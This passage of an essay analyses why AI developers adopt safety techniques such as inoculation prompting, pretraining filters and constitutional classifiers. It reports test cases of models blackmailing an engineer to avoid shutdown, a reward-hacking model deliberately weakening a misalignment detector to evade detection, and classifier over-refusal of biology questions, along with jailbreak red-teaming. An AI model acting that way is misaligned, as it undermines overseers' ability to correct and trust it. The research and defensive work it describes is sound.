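When their paper appeared in January 2026, Anthropic was already selling models trained in a related way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded partly by writing synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (its description of how Claude should behave) and stories about AI systems that act admirably. It trained a base model on these before the usual supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

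In experiments, a large set of such documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied their paper's techniques, which also include better SFT examples, to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

### Permission to misbehave

Inoculation prompting addresses a problem that arises after pretraining. Suppose a developer trains a model on programming tasks, and some of the solutions cheat by hard-coding the answers the tests expect. The model learns to cheat, and it may also start to misbehave in other settings. Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code became more likely to express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

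In October 2025 two groups published the same remedy for training data that teaches bad behaviour. The developer adds an instruction asking for that behaviour to the training examples, trains as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. For example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English, still often in capitals.

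The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment on three datasets that normally cause it. The models kept the narrow habit that each dataset taught, such as writing insecure code, but the habit rarely spread to other behaviour.

Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising. SFT changes a model more when an example is unlikely under its current habits. If the model gives a cheating answer probability p, the loss is −log p, and the push towards cheating (the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of cheating) has size

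1 − p

If a model would cheat 2% of the time on an ordinary request, training on an example of cheating pushes it toward cheating with a strength of 0.98 (1 − 0.02). If permission to cheat raises the rate to 90%, the strength falls to 0.10 (1 − 0.90). Training then changes the model much less, and some of that change may apply only when the model has permission.

Several results fit this account. A nearly identical instruction that didn't mention the errors in the code did nothing to prevent misalignment. In another experiment, an instruction that referred to an invented fact worked only after the team had taught the model that fact. But Tan and colleagues can't explain why telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out the broad misalignment, even though that sentence had never appeared in training.

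The other paper, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also called *Inoculation Prompting*, looked more closely at useful skills. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that all cheated. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on the given test, the resulting model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than when it was trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also outperformed the original model. It had apparently learned Python and how to follow a request from the dishonest examples while picking up less of the dishonesty.

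The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But it could be sensitive to small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did. A developer also has to know which behaviour to name. In two of the six models tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to.

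Both October papers used only supervised fine-tuning. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a test in reinforcement learning, where a model discovers cheating for itself. According to The Decoder, a model that had learned to reward hack also built a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid being caught. After RLHF, the model behaved well in conversation but not when programming. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made sabotage and lying more likely.

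Anthropic then tried telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. Intelligibberish's *Tell Your AI Cheating Is OK* (2026), an unsigned web article, quotes one version of the instruction, "your task is just to make the grading script pass". It reports that misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, even though the models still cheated at rates above 99%. The suggested reason is that the model had learned from pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad behavior, and that permission broke this association.

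### What developers say they use

Google took up labelling quickly. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google had good results on toxicity after adding markers to only a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, the model behind its chatbot Bard from May 2023. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a later family of models, lists "conditional pre-training" alongside data filtering.

More developers report filtering, and they were doing it before *Deep Ignorance* came out. *Gemini* (2023), the report on Google's first Gemini models, describes removing harmful content from pretraining data. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards among the material OpenAI filters out.

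OpenAI used those filters again for its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains. OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Reflection AI reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* that it removed sexual material and personal data and plans to add filters for more specific harms.

Whether Anthropic filters pretraining data is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues include it among developers that have publicly mentioned filtering, but Chen and colleagues present their work as an experiment and don't say that any Claude model uses it. Anthropic has also tried GRAM, an alternative to filtering meant to give developers more control over who can use a model's dual-use knowledge. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any Claude model.

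For inoculation prompting, the only report of production use is second-hand: Intelligibberish states that Anthropic was putting it into Claude's training by February 2026.

| Technique | Paper | Reported use in a deployed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling pretraining text | February 2023 | Google's PaLM 2, May 2023 | 3 months after the paper |
| Filtering out weapons knowledge | August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024 | 15 months before |
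| Documents about well-behaved AI | January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 months before |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | Claude, by February 2026 (second-hand) | up to 4 months after |

In two of the four rows, the developer used the technique before the paper was published, so researchers who look only for companies copying published work will miss a good deal of adoption.

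They will also struggle to learn how strong the adopted versions are. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers that mentioned filtering had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI and co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright risk. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a standard report card on the harmful content in each dataset, which would at least make developers' filters easier to compare.

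### What it costs to try a change

Tice and colleagues give the best figures for how the compute needed for a trial depends on the training stage, because they added the same kind of document at three points in training. A full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The other two figures in the table are estimates based on each stage's share of the training tokens.

| When the documents went in | Synthetic tokens | GPU-hours per trial | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Average capability score |
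|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | – | – | 49% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 20,000 | $40,000 | 45% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 1,800 | $3,600 | 47% |
| One extra billion tokens at the end | 0.5 billion | 36 | $73 | 47% |

The code is much the same in every case, but the most expensive trial costs over 500 times as much as the cheapest. The cheap version, which adds the documents only at the end, kept most of the benefit. After post-training, its models chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models that had the documents throughout.

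For larger models, the difference in cost between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) becomes a serious budget concern. Olmo 3's main pretraining run cost about as much as a hundred of its SFT trials.

Testing a data filter without a full pretraining run costs less but can mislead. When Chen and colleagues compared ways of spotting dangerous documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on a set of test documents. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it to double-check documents that a smaller model had flagged. The problem appeared only after pretraining, when the model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than it had with no filter.

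Results also don't carry over exactly from one model size to another. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tests removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, found that filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, learning medicine, the subject the filter targeted, took about 7,000 times as much computing. This is encouraging for anyone trying to remove a subject, but a filter that catches the wrong text could also do more damage at full size than in a small trial.

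The training stage affects how easily a technique fits, but adoption so far doesn't support the prediction that developers avoid changing pretraining. They already cleaned the data to remove duplicates, spam and personal details. Removing text about weapons as well takes a classifier and another pass through the data, and the developer can use the result to train its next planned model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took 80 GPUs about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours. That adds noticeably to a small model's compute budget but very little to a large model's, and the developer can reuse the filtered data.

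Developers can't try many versions of a dataset in pretraining, because even comparing a strict filter with a mild one at full size takes a lot of compute. That may be why OpenAI halved some biology datasets instead of dropping them, though it doesn't give its reasons. Anthropic added its synthetic documents after pretraining, when a trial takes less compute. Kutasov and colleagues say they ran most of their experiments on training examples with SFT because it was fast, and that trying many versions of a dataset was one of the most important parts of the work.

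OpenAI has given a different reason for relying mainly on post-training. Its GPT-4o system card says that filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, and removing virology papers from the training data would also make the model less useful to the researcher. This problem would remain even if pretraining were free, so the cost of trials explains only part of the preference for later stages.

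Commercial payoff is a poor explanation for filtering out weapons knowledge, because the filtering brings in no customers and the large developers could have skipped it without anyone noticing. But ease of fitting into training can't alone explain why they did it. Chen and colleagues point to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to limiting this kind of risk, and OpenAI presents its filter as a safety measure. Developers were probably motivated by concern about misuse, and the data-cleaning systems they already ran made the filtering easy to add.

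### Whether less cheating is a product benefit

The payoff explanation is more plausible for inoculation prompting. A programmer who asks for working code and gets a function that passes the tests but doesn't otherwise work has bought a faulty product. If inoculation reduces that kind of cheating, Anthropic may have adopted it for the same reason any company fixes a defect. When Anthropic released the Claude 4 models in May 2025, it listed reward hacking among the risks it had tested for, so it was watching for the problem before either October paper came out.

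Wichers and colleagues' experiment supports this reading, since their inoculated model wrote more correct code. But the benefit depended on bad training data. A developer that can remove the dishonest solutions, or write tests that are harder to cheat, has less need of inoculation. Wichers and colleagues recommend the method for cases where these fixes are too expensive or impossible, so their case for it rests largely on how easily it fits into training.

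Anthropic's own study is evidence against the commercial explanation. If the figures in Intelligibberish are right, the inoculated models cheated in training almost every time, so a customer who wanted fewer faked solutions would have gained nothing. Inoculation instead reduced sabotage and deception, which would certainly matter to businesses that let an AI agent work unsupervised on their software, but no one has published evidence that these businesses choose between models based on those behaviors.

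Inoculation prompting also takes so little effort that developers' use of it is weak evidence of their motive. It involves adding a sentence to training prompts, and requires no new data, no new loss function and no GPU-hours beyond the planned training run. A slight hope of better code or a slight worry about sabotage would be reason enough to try it.

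## Constitutional classifiers: an added system with running costs

A constitutional classifier is a separate AI model that checks a user's request and the main model's answer, and blocks the exchange if it involves one of a few dangerous subjects, such as making biological weapons. The developer has to train the classifier, connect it to every product and pay to run it on customers' messages. Customers get a model that costs more to run and sometimes refuses harmless questions. Because the classifiers fit poorly into training and have a negative commercial payoff, both explanations predict slow adoption or none. Yet Anthropic deployed them in May 2025, four months after publishing the method.

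The best-supported reason Anthropic adopted the classifiers is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment not to release a sufficiently dangerous model without stronger safeguards. The classifiers also let Anthropic sell a better model, which fits the payoff explanation, but in 2025 the only known obstacle to selling it was Anthropic's own policy.

### What Anthropic had to build

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a written list of rules, as in Constitutional AI, but use it to train a filter instead of the chatbot. In the list for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. Training has four steps:

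1. A model without safety training writes requests and answers on both the permitted and the forbidden subjects.
2. Software translates, rewords and disguises these examples, so that the classifiers see each one in many forms.
3. Another model invents new attempts to get round the safeguards, and these join the training data.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes one language model to judge requests and another to judge answers, adding plenty of harmless text so that they don't block too much.

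The classifier for answers has to work while the main model is still writing, because users expect to see text appear at once. After each token t, it estimates the probability p_t that the whole answer will turn out harmful, and it stops the answer if p_t passes a threshold. In training, the loss at each token is

−log p_t if the full answer is harmful, and −log(1 − p_t) if it is harmless.

The classifiers are only part of the system. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists slower, more powerful classifiers that check conversations afterwards, rewards of up to $26,000 for outsiders who find a serious weakness, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets for ways around the safeguards. Staff also vet customers who have a legitimate need to use the model without the classifiers.

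### The cost in 2025

Anthropic built an early prototype to be as hard to defeat as possible, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product. To test it, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to defeat it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got detailed answers to all ten test questions.

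Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, using a smaller model and a longer list of permitted subjects. They tested it on thousands of machine-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Of these, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its ordinary refusal training, compared with fewer than 5% when the classifiers were added.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate in ordinary Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could be noticeably higher or lower. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry.

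The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Leike, who had since joined Anthropic and co-written the paper, had thought that a 10% tax might be prohibitive. The added computing was more than twice that, even without counting the refusals.

Anthropic could more easily have prompted an existing Claude model to act as the filter, with no new training. Sharma and colleagues tested three versions of this, and all three needed more computing than the trained classifiers, refused more harmless requests and stopped fewer attacks. Anthropic put in the extra work to get a filter that was cheaper to run and less annoying to customers. So once it had decided to have a filter, commercial payoff mattered more than ease of fitting into training in choosing which kind.

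### The commitment behind the launch

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, adopted in September 2023, tied safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Under the version in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or already had the stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

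Anthropic committed to using classifiers before it published its research on the technique. Its October 2024 plan for meeting ASL-3 included classifiers that would check requests and answers in real time. The research paper followed in January 2025, and the classifiers went live with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 was past the threshold. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to these weapons, and Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger. It limited the classifiers to biological weapons at first and described their computing cost only as "moderate".

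Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day. Sonnet 4 fell well short of the threshold in Anthropic's tests, so the company released it under the older, weaker standard. Anthropic had the same classifiers ready for both models but used its full ASL-3 safeguards only where its policy called for them. This choice is hard to explain by how easy the classifiers were to add. Commercial payoff might explain some of it, because Sonnet 4 was the cheaper model and the same classifier would have raised its running costs by a larger percentage, but Anthropic gave the test results as its reason.

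In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite in 2026, makes the most direct claim about cause. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy. He writes that researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of it, and that it also got busy people in other departments to cooperate. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, so he has a stake in their success. But he also criticises much of the old policy in the essay and says he is "pretty uncertain" that this robustness was worth the effort, which someone writing mainly to defend the policy would probably have left out.

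### Permission to sell as a payoff

On the payoff explanation, Anthropic added the classifiers because it could not sell Opus 4 without them. Adding a quarter to a model's running costs is worth it if the alternative is not selling the model. Anthropic has made a similar argument. Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company says the policy gives it an economic reason to finish safeguards on time, since it would lose customers if it could not release new models. Claude was bringing in over $2 billion a year at the time.

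This explains why Anthropic hurried and why it kept the classifiers narrow. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Perrigo that the company was not trying to block every possible misuse, only the most pernicious. But it doesn't explain why the release depended on classifiers. No law required them, and no customer is known to have asked for them. As Perrigo notes, the policy was voluntary, and breaking it carried no outside penalty except possible damage to Anthropic's reputation.

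Anthropic could also change the policy. Eight days before the launch, it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 standard for protecting the model from theft no longer covered sophisticated insiders. So the company was willing to narrow a commitment shortly before a deadline, but it chose to meet, rather than narrow, the standard that the classifiers were intended to satisfy.

An episode a year later, when the obstacle came from outside the company, is better evidence that safeguards can permit a sale. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic had to withdraw both models worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after 19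 days and that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which government researchers had tested. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding, one of the main things its customers pay for.

In that case, a classifier that made the product slightly worse helped return it to the market, so its payoff was positive. But the case concerns hacking, and nobody at Anthropic could have counted on it in May 2025. It therefore supports the payoff explanation more for what developers do now than for the original decision.

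### Leaving training untouched

A defender of the fit explanation can point out that the classifiers are separate from the main model, so Anthropic didn't have to change how it trained Claude and can update or remove a classifier without retraining anything else. Anthropic could also build the classifiers with tools it already had, by fine-tuning its own small models on text written by other models.

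The same is true of a text watermark, but the classifiers needed far more work. By Karnofsky's account, staff had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve Claude, keep those systems fast and cheap, and update them whenever the classifiers changed. They also had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure that other companies selling access to Claude ran the same classifiers. This work fell to departments with different managers and priorities. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, some people would have prioritized it and others wouldn't, leaving the models poorly protected.

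More evidence therefore supports the explanation based on commercial payoff than the one based on ease of fitting into training. A separate filter spared Anthropic from retraining Claude, but nothing suggests the company wanted one for that reason.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and open-weight models

OpenAI adopted a policy broadly like Anthropic's in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) adds in a review of its own policy that some other companies have since built similar classifiers for biological weapons, but it doesn't name them.

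OpenAI is the clearest example. In July 2025, two months after Opus 4, it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause serious harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as highly capable in biology under its own policy. It screened conversations in two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the first as a fast filter that picks out anything related to biology, so that the more expensive check runs only when needed. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had a policy, got ambiguous test results and then added safeguards, which suggests that the commitments mattered at both companies. But OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic do the same without obvious commercial harm.

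Less is public about Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes misuse detectors that cost very little to run and can pass doubtful cases to a more expensive model. This shows interest in the same kind of system, but not when or why Google began screening Gemini's traffic for biological weapons.

Developers rarely announce that they lack a safeguard, so it is hard to list those without one. Anthropic noted in May 2025 that classifiers of this kind were not yet the standard approach for language models, so the prediction of slow adoption held for most of the industry then. The early adopters had written commitments, but they also had some of the most capable models and the most money, either of which could explain why they adopted first.

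Developers of open-weight models cannot enforce a classifier, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without one. The absence of an enforced classifier on these models is therefore not evidence for either explanation.

### How the cost fell

Before launching the classifiers with Opus 4, Anthropic cut their refusals from 44% of traffic in an early version to an increase of 0.38 percentage points in a later one. Without that reduction, the classifiers could hardly have gone into a product. Most of the saving in computing came eight months after the launch, in the January 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

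The researchers first changed the system so that one classifier reads the request and the answer together, because text that looks innocent alone may be harmful in context. This made the system harder to defeat but required 50% more computing. They offset the increase by checking most conversations less thoroughly.

| System | Computing, relative to the earlier design | Production traffic refused |
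|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (earlier design) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A probe is a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes anyway as it writes. If ψ stands for those numbers at some point in the answer, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

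σ(w · ψ + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. If that classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is about 0.055 units, since the probe is almost free. In the version with two classifiers, the small one cost a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of exchanges:

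1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43 units

The probe therefore cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system's overhead is roughly 1% on Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7%. That system was also the hardest of the four to defeat in testing.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic advertised, from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the earlier design again, with different rules and settings, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The drop from that figure is about a third.

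Cunningham and colleagues write that costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the first system, although Sharma and colleagues had called it viable a year before. They can both be right if Anthropic was willing to pay those costs. If low cost had been a condition of adoption, Anthropic would have waited for the 2026 version. It adopted the expensive one, and the daily running costs then gave it a strong reason to make the system cheaper.

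### Fable 5 and the biologists

Refusals rose in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that diverted almost all questions about biology to a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task and that the over-blocking became a running joke. Anthropic said its tests had found that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon significant help they couldn't find elsewhere. In August it rewrote the classifiers' rules, which cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%, but it still restricted subjects such as virology and toxicology.

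Like over-refusal, the classifiers mostly burden a few customers, such as Benchling, which Anthropic (2025) lists as a company using Claude for biological research.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 four months after dropping its implied promise to hold back models unilaterally if safeguards weren't ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company's main reason for dropping it was that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down and others didn't. If only the old promise had kept the classifiers in place, we would expect Anthropic to have relaxed them for this launch. Instead, it accepted more wrongly blocked questions than with any earlier deployed model it has described. This suggests that concern about biological weapons explains some of the effect Karnofsky credits to the policy, though it is not a clean test, because the new policy still includes safeguards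 that Anthropic intends to keep whatever its rivals do.

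## Why fit and payoff are hard to separate

Developers consider both how much a technique will earn and how much work it takes to add, and each can affect the other. A technique becomes easier to add once it sells, and developers have more chances to find it useful if it is easy to add. As a result, a widely adopted technique will often have high fit and high payoff by the time anyone studies it, whichever it started with. Researchers who study how farmers, consumers and companies adopt new ideas have argued over a similar problem since the 1950s, and most of their evidence suggests that both fit and payoff matter.

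### How payoff and fit produce each other

A company that expects to make money from a technique assigns engineers to it, and they build tools that make it easier to use again. This is partly why OpenAI's alignment work on a new model fell from nine months to three. Other firms may start selling the data the technique needs. Later developers find the tools and suppliers already in place, so the technique looks as if it had always fitted into training.

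Hybrid corn is an older example. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for different parts of the United States, and some areas got theirs later than others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, traced the delays to how profitable it was for seed producers to enter each area, which depended on market density and the cost of developing and selling the seed. In neglected areas, the available hybrids didn't suit local conditions because nobody had expected to earn enough by breeding better ones.

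Ease can also come first. Suppose each trial of a technique has a 5% chance of turning up a valuable use. A team that can afford two trials has about a 10% chance of finding one, and a team that can afford 40 has about an 87% chance:

1 − 0.95^2 ≈ 0.10

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87

If one technique costs twenty times as much to try as another, developers will probably learn the payoff of only the cheaper one, even if both started out equally promising. DPO probably benefited from this because its training runs are cheap.

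Both effects take time, so fit has to be judged as of the date of the decision. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983), a survey of a field with over 3,000 publications, gives the example of the pocket calculator, which cost about $250 in 1972 and about $10 a few years later. The later price can't explain why anyone bought one in 1972. Yet most studies in the field asked people for their present views and used the answers to explain decisions made years before. Rogers recommends measuring an innovation's qualities first and then waiting to see who adopts it.

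A technique's fit should be judged at the date a company decided to adopt it, which differs between companies. RLHF fitted badly into training at OpenAI in 2017 and much better at Meta in 2023, so the two companies' decisions are different evidence. Even the decision date can be too late, because a developer that expects a technique to make money may spend a year building tools for it before formally deciding to put it in a product. By then, the good fit is partly a result of the expected payoff. The date when the developer first committed staff is safer, though outsiders seldom know it.

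### A rule that contains both

Suppose a developer adopts a technique whenever

P > C

where P is the payoff it expects, after running costs, and C is the cost of fitting the technique into training. The table applies this rule to eight imaginary techniques, with P and C in millions of dollars.

| Set | Technique | Expected payoff (P) | Cost of fitting in (C) | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs vary widely | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | No |
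| | 2 | 1 | 3 | No |
| | 3 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| | 4 | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Costs vary widely | 5 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| | 6 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| | 7 | 4 | 10 | No |
| | 8 | 5 | 30 | No |

Among techniques 1 to 4, adopted and rejected techniques both cost an average of $2.5 million to fit into training, but the average payoff was $14 million for the adopted ones and $0.75 million for the rejected ones. Among techniques 5 to 8, both groups had an average payoff of $4.5 million, but the adopted ones cost an average of $1.5 million to fit in and the rejected ones $20 million. A researcher who saw only the first four would conclude that payoff alone decides adoption, and one who saw only the last four would conclude that ease alone does, even though the developer followed the same rule for all eight.

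More generally, suppose that payoffs and costs are unrelated to each other and have standard deviations s_P and s_C. The correlation between a technique's payoff and its net value, P − C, is

s_P / √(s_P² + s_C²)

The correlation between a technique's cost and its net value is the same fraction with s_C on top and a minus sign in front. If payoffs vary three times as much as costs, net value has a correlation of 0.95 with payoff and −0.32 with cost. These become 0.32 and −0.95 if costs vary three times as much as payoffs. So a strong link between payoff and adoption may only mean that payoffs varied more than costs among the techniques someone chose to study.

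DPO and PPO resemble the second set because they differ much more in the engineering they need than in their results, so ease was always likely to look decisive. Text watermarks resemble the first set. Every large developer could add one easily, so differences in adoption had to come from something else, such as how many users each developer expected to lose. We can't tell from either case which factor matters more in general.

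### Whether, when and in which version

People who disagree about why developers adopted a technique are sometimes answering different questions. One may be explaining why developers use it at all, and another why they started in a particular year or chose a particular form.

Suppose a technique has an expected payoff of $6 million and would cost $10 million to fit into training today. If better tools cut that cost by 30% a year, it falls to $7 million after one year and $4.9 million after two, at which point the developer adopts the technique. If the payoff were $12 million, the developer would adopt it immediately. If the payoff were negative, the developer would never adopt it, however cheap it became. In this example, the payoff determines whether the developer ever adopts the technique, while the timing depends on the falling cost.

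Suppose a technique comes in two versions. The full version has a payoff of $12 million and costs $8 million to fit into training, for a net gain of $4 million. A simpler version has a payoff of $10 million and costs $2 million, for a net gain of $8 million. The developer chooses the simpler version because it is easier to fit in, but would choose neither without the payoff. OpenAI may have made a choice like this in 2022, when it sold models trained with FeedME before it sold one trained with PPO.

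Griliches separated similar questions about the adoption of hybrid corn. He fitted an S-shaped curve to each area's records, with one number for when farmers began using hybrids, one for how quickly use grew, and one for the level at which it settled. This let him explain each number separately.

Adoptions are hard to count because adopters change what they adopt. Rogers calls this re-invention and admits that researchers overlooked it for about 35 years. Meta modified the DPO loss, but few people would deny that it used DPO. DeepSeek's scoring of whole proofs is harder to classify, because it counts as process supervision only under a loose definition. A researcher who chooses the definition after seeing the outcomes can make either explanation, fit or payoff, look stronger.

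### Evidence from other innovations

Rogers describes innovations by five attributes, three of which relate most directly to fit and payoff. Relative advantage is how much better an innovation seems than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it seems to match people's values, past experience and needs. Trialability is how much people can try it out on a small scale. The other two are observability, which is how easily others can see the results, and complexity.

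Relative advantage corresponds roughly to payoff, and compatibility to fit. But Rogers counts low initial cost and saved effort as relative advantages, though both belong partly to fit, and compatibility includes meeting a need, which is a reason to pay for something. The distinction between relative advantage and compatibility was also not very clear in the survey responses of 100 high school principals in Holloway's 1977 study, which Rogers cites. *Purchase Intentions and the Dimensions of Innovation* (Holak and Lehmann, 1990) found that the attributes also affect one another, so a study that treats them as independent may attribute one's effect to another.

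Economists and sociologists argued for years about whether payoff or fit mattered more. Griliches thought that economic variables would largely account for technological change in the long run. Profitability explained about 30% of the variation in how fast hybrid corn spread. Rogers called it ridiculous to treat economic factors as the only predictors, and suggested that Griliches should have interviewed a Midwestern farmer. Studies of hybrid sorghum in Kansas found that compatibility mattered more than profitability. In 1980 the economist Dixon reanalysed the corn data and concluded that profitability and compatibility were complements in explaining adoption, not substitutes. The rule P > C implies the same, since making a technique easier to add leads to adoption only if the technique has some payoff.

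Tornatzky and Klein (1982), in *Innovation characteristics and innovation adoption-implementation*, reviewed 75 articles to find out which attributes had a consistent relationship with adoption. They compared the articles' methods with an ideal design, then counted how often each attribute had a positive or negative correlation with adoption. If an attribute made no difference, positive and negative results should be equally common. All five usable correlations for relative advantage were positive, and the probability of that happening by chance is

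0.5^5 ≈ 0.031

For compatibility, the probability was 0.046, which corresponds to at least 10 positive results out of 13. For complexity, six of seven results were negative, with a probability of 0.062, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. Tornatzky and Klein concluded that these three attributes had the most consistent relationships with adoption.

That method treats weak and strong correlations alike, so it can't show whether relative advantage matters more than compatibility. It also used few results. Only seven of the 21 studies that looked at complexity reported enough data to include.

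Weigel, Hazen and colleagues (2014), in *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems*, measured how strongly the characteristics of technologies such as online banking and e-mail correlated with adoption across 58 later articles. The average correlation was 0.42 for relative advantage, 0.43 for compatibility, 0.32 for trialability and −0.28 for complexity. Squaring the correlations shows that relative advantage and compatibility each account for about 18% of the variation in adoption, but these shares may overlap. The results also varied widely, with an estimated 80% of the true correlations for compatibility lying between 0.19 and 0.66. Weigel and colleagues included only articles that cited Tornatzky and Klein, and they counted an intention to adopt as well as actual adoption.

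AI developers are organisations, so Vagnani and Volpe's (2017) review, *Innovation attributes and managers' decisions about the adoption of innovations in organizations*, is a closer match. Relative advantage, compatibility and complexity again had the most influence across the 165 studies reviewed, and trialability had the weakest correlation with adoption. Estimates changed when researchers measured intentions instead of decisions. Vagnani and Volpe also treat compatibility as a source of payoff, because a technology that takes less effort to integrate has a higher expected net benefit.

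The low ranking of trialability counts somewhat against the idea that cheap trials drive adoption. But the cost of each trial probably matters more to an AI developer than to a company choosing a finished product, such as an accounting system. The company may need only one trial to see whether the product works, while the developer may need dozens of training runs to find settings that work.

*Diffusion of Innovations* also explains why safety techniques may spread slowly even when they are worth having. Rogers calls insurance, vaccination and seat belts preventive innovations, because people adopt them to avoid something that may never happen. Their benefits are hard to demonstrate, and seat-belt use in the United States had levelled off at 20 to 25% when he wrote. The benefits of a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons are hard to demonstrate too. If it works, nothing happens,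 so a developer may underestimate its payoff.

*Introduction of shared electronic records*, a 2008 case study of health services, argues that complex changes to a service are inherently unpredictable and that looking for reproducible effect sizes is probably fruitless. That seems too pessimistic for DPO, which a small team could copy from a published recipe, but closer to the truth for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which depended on cooperation between several departments. None of these reviews covers alignment techniques. They are good evidence that both fit and payoff matter, but they can't show how much each matters at a company like Anthropic.

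### Ideas that suit the available tools

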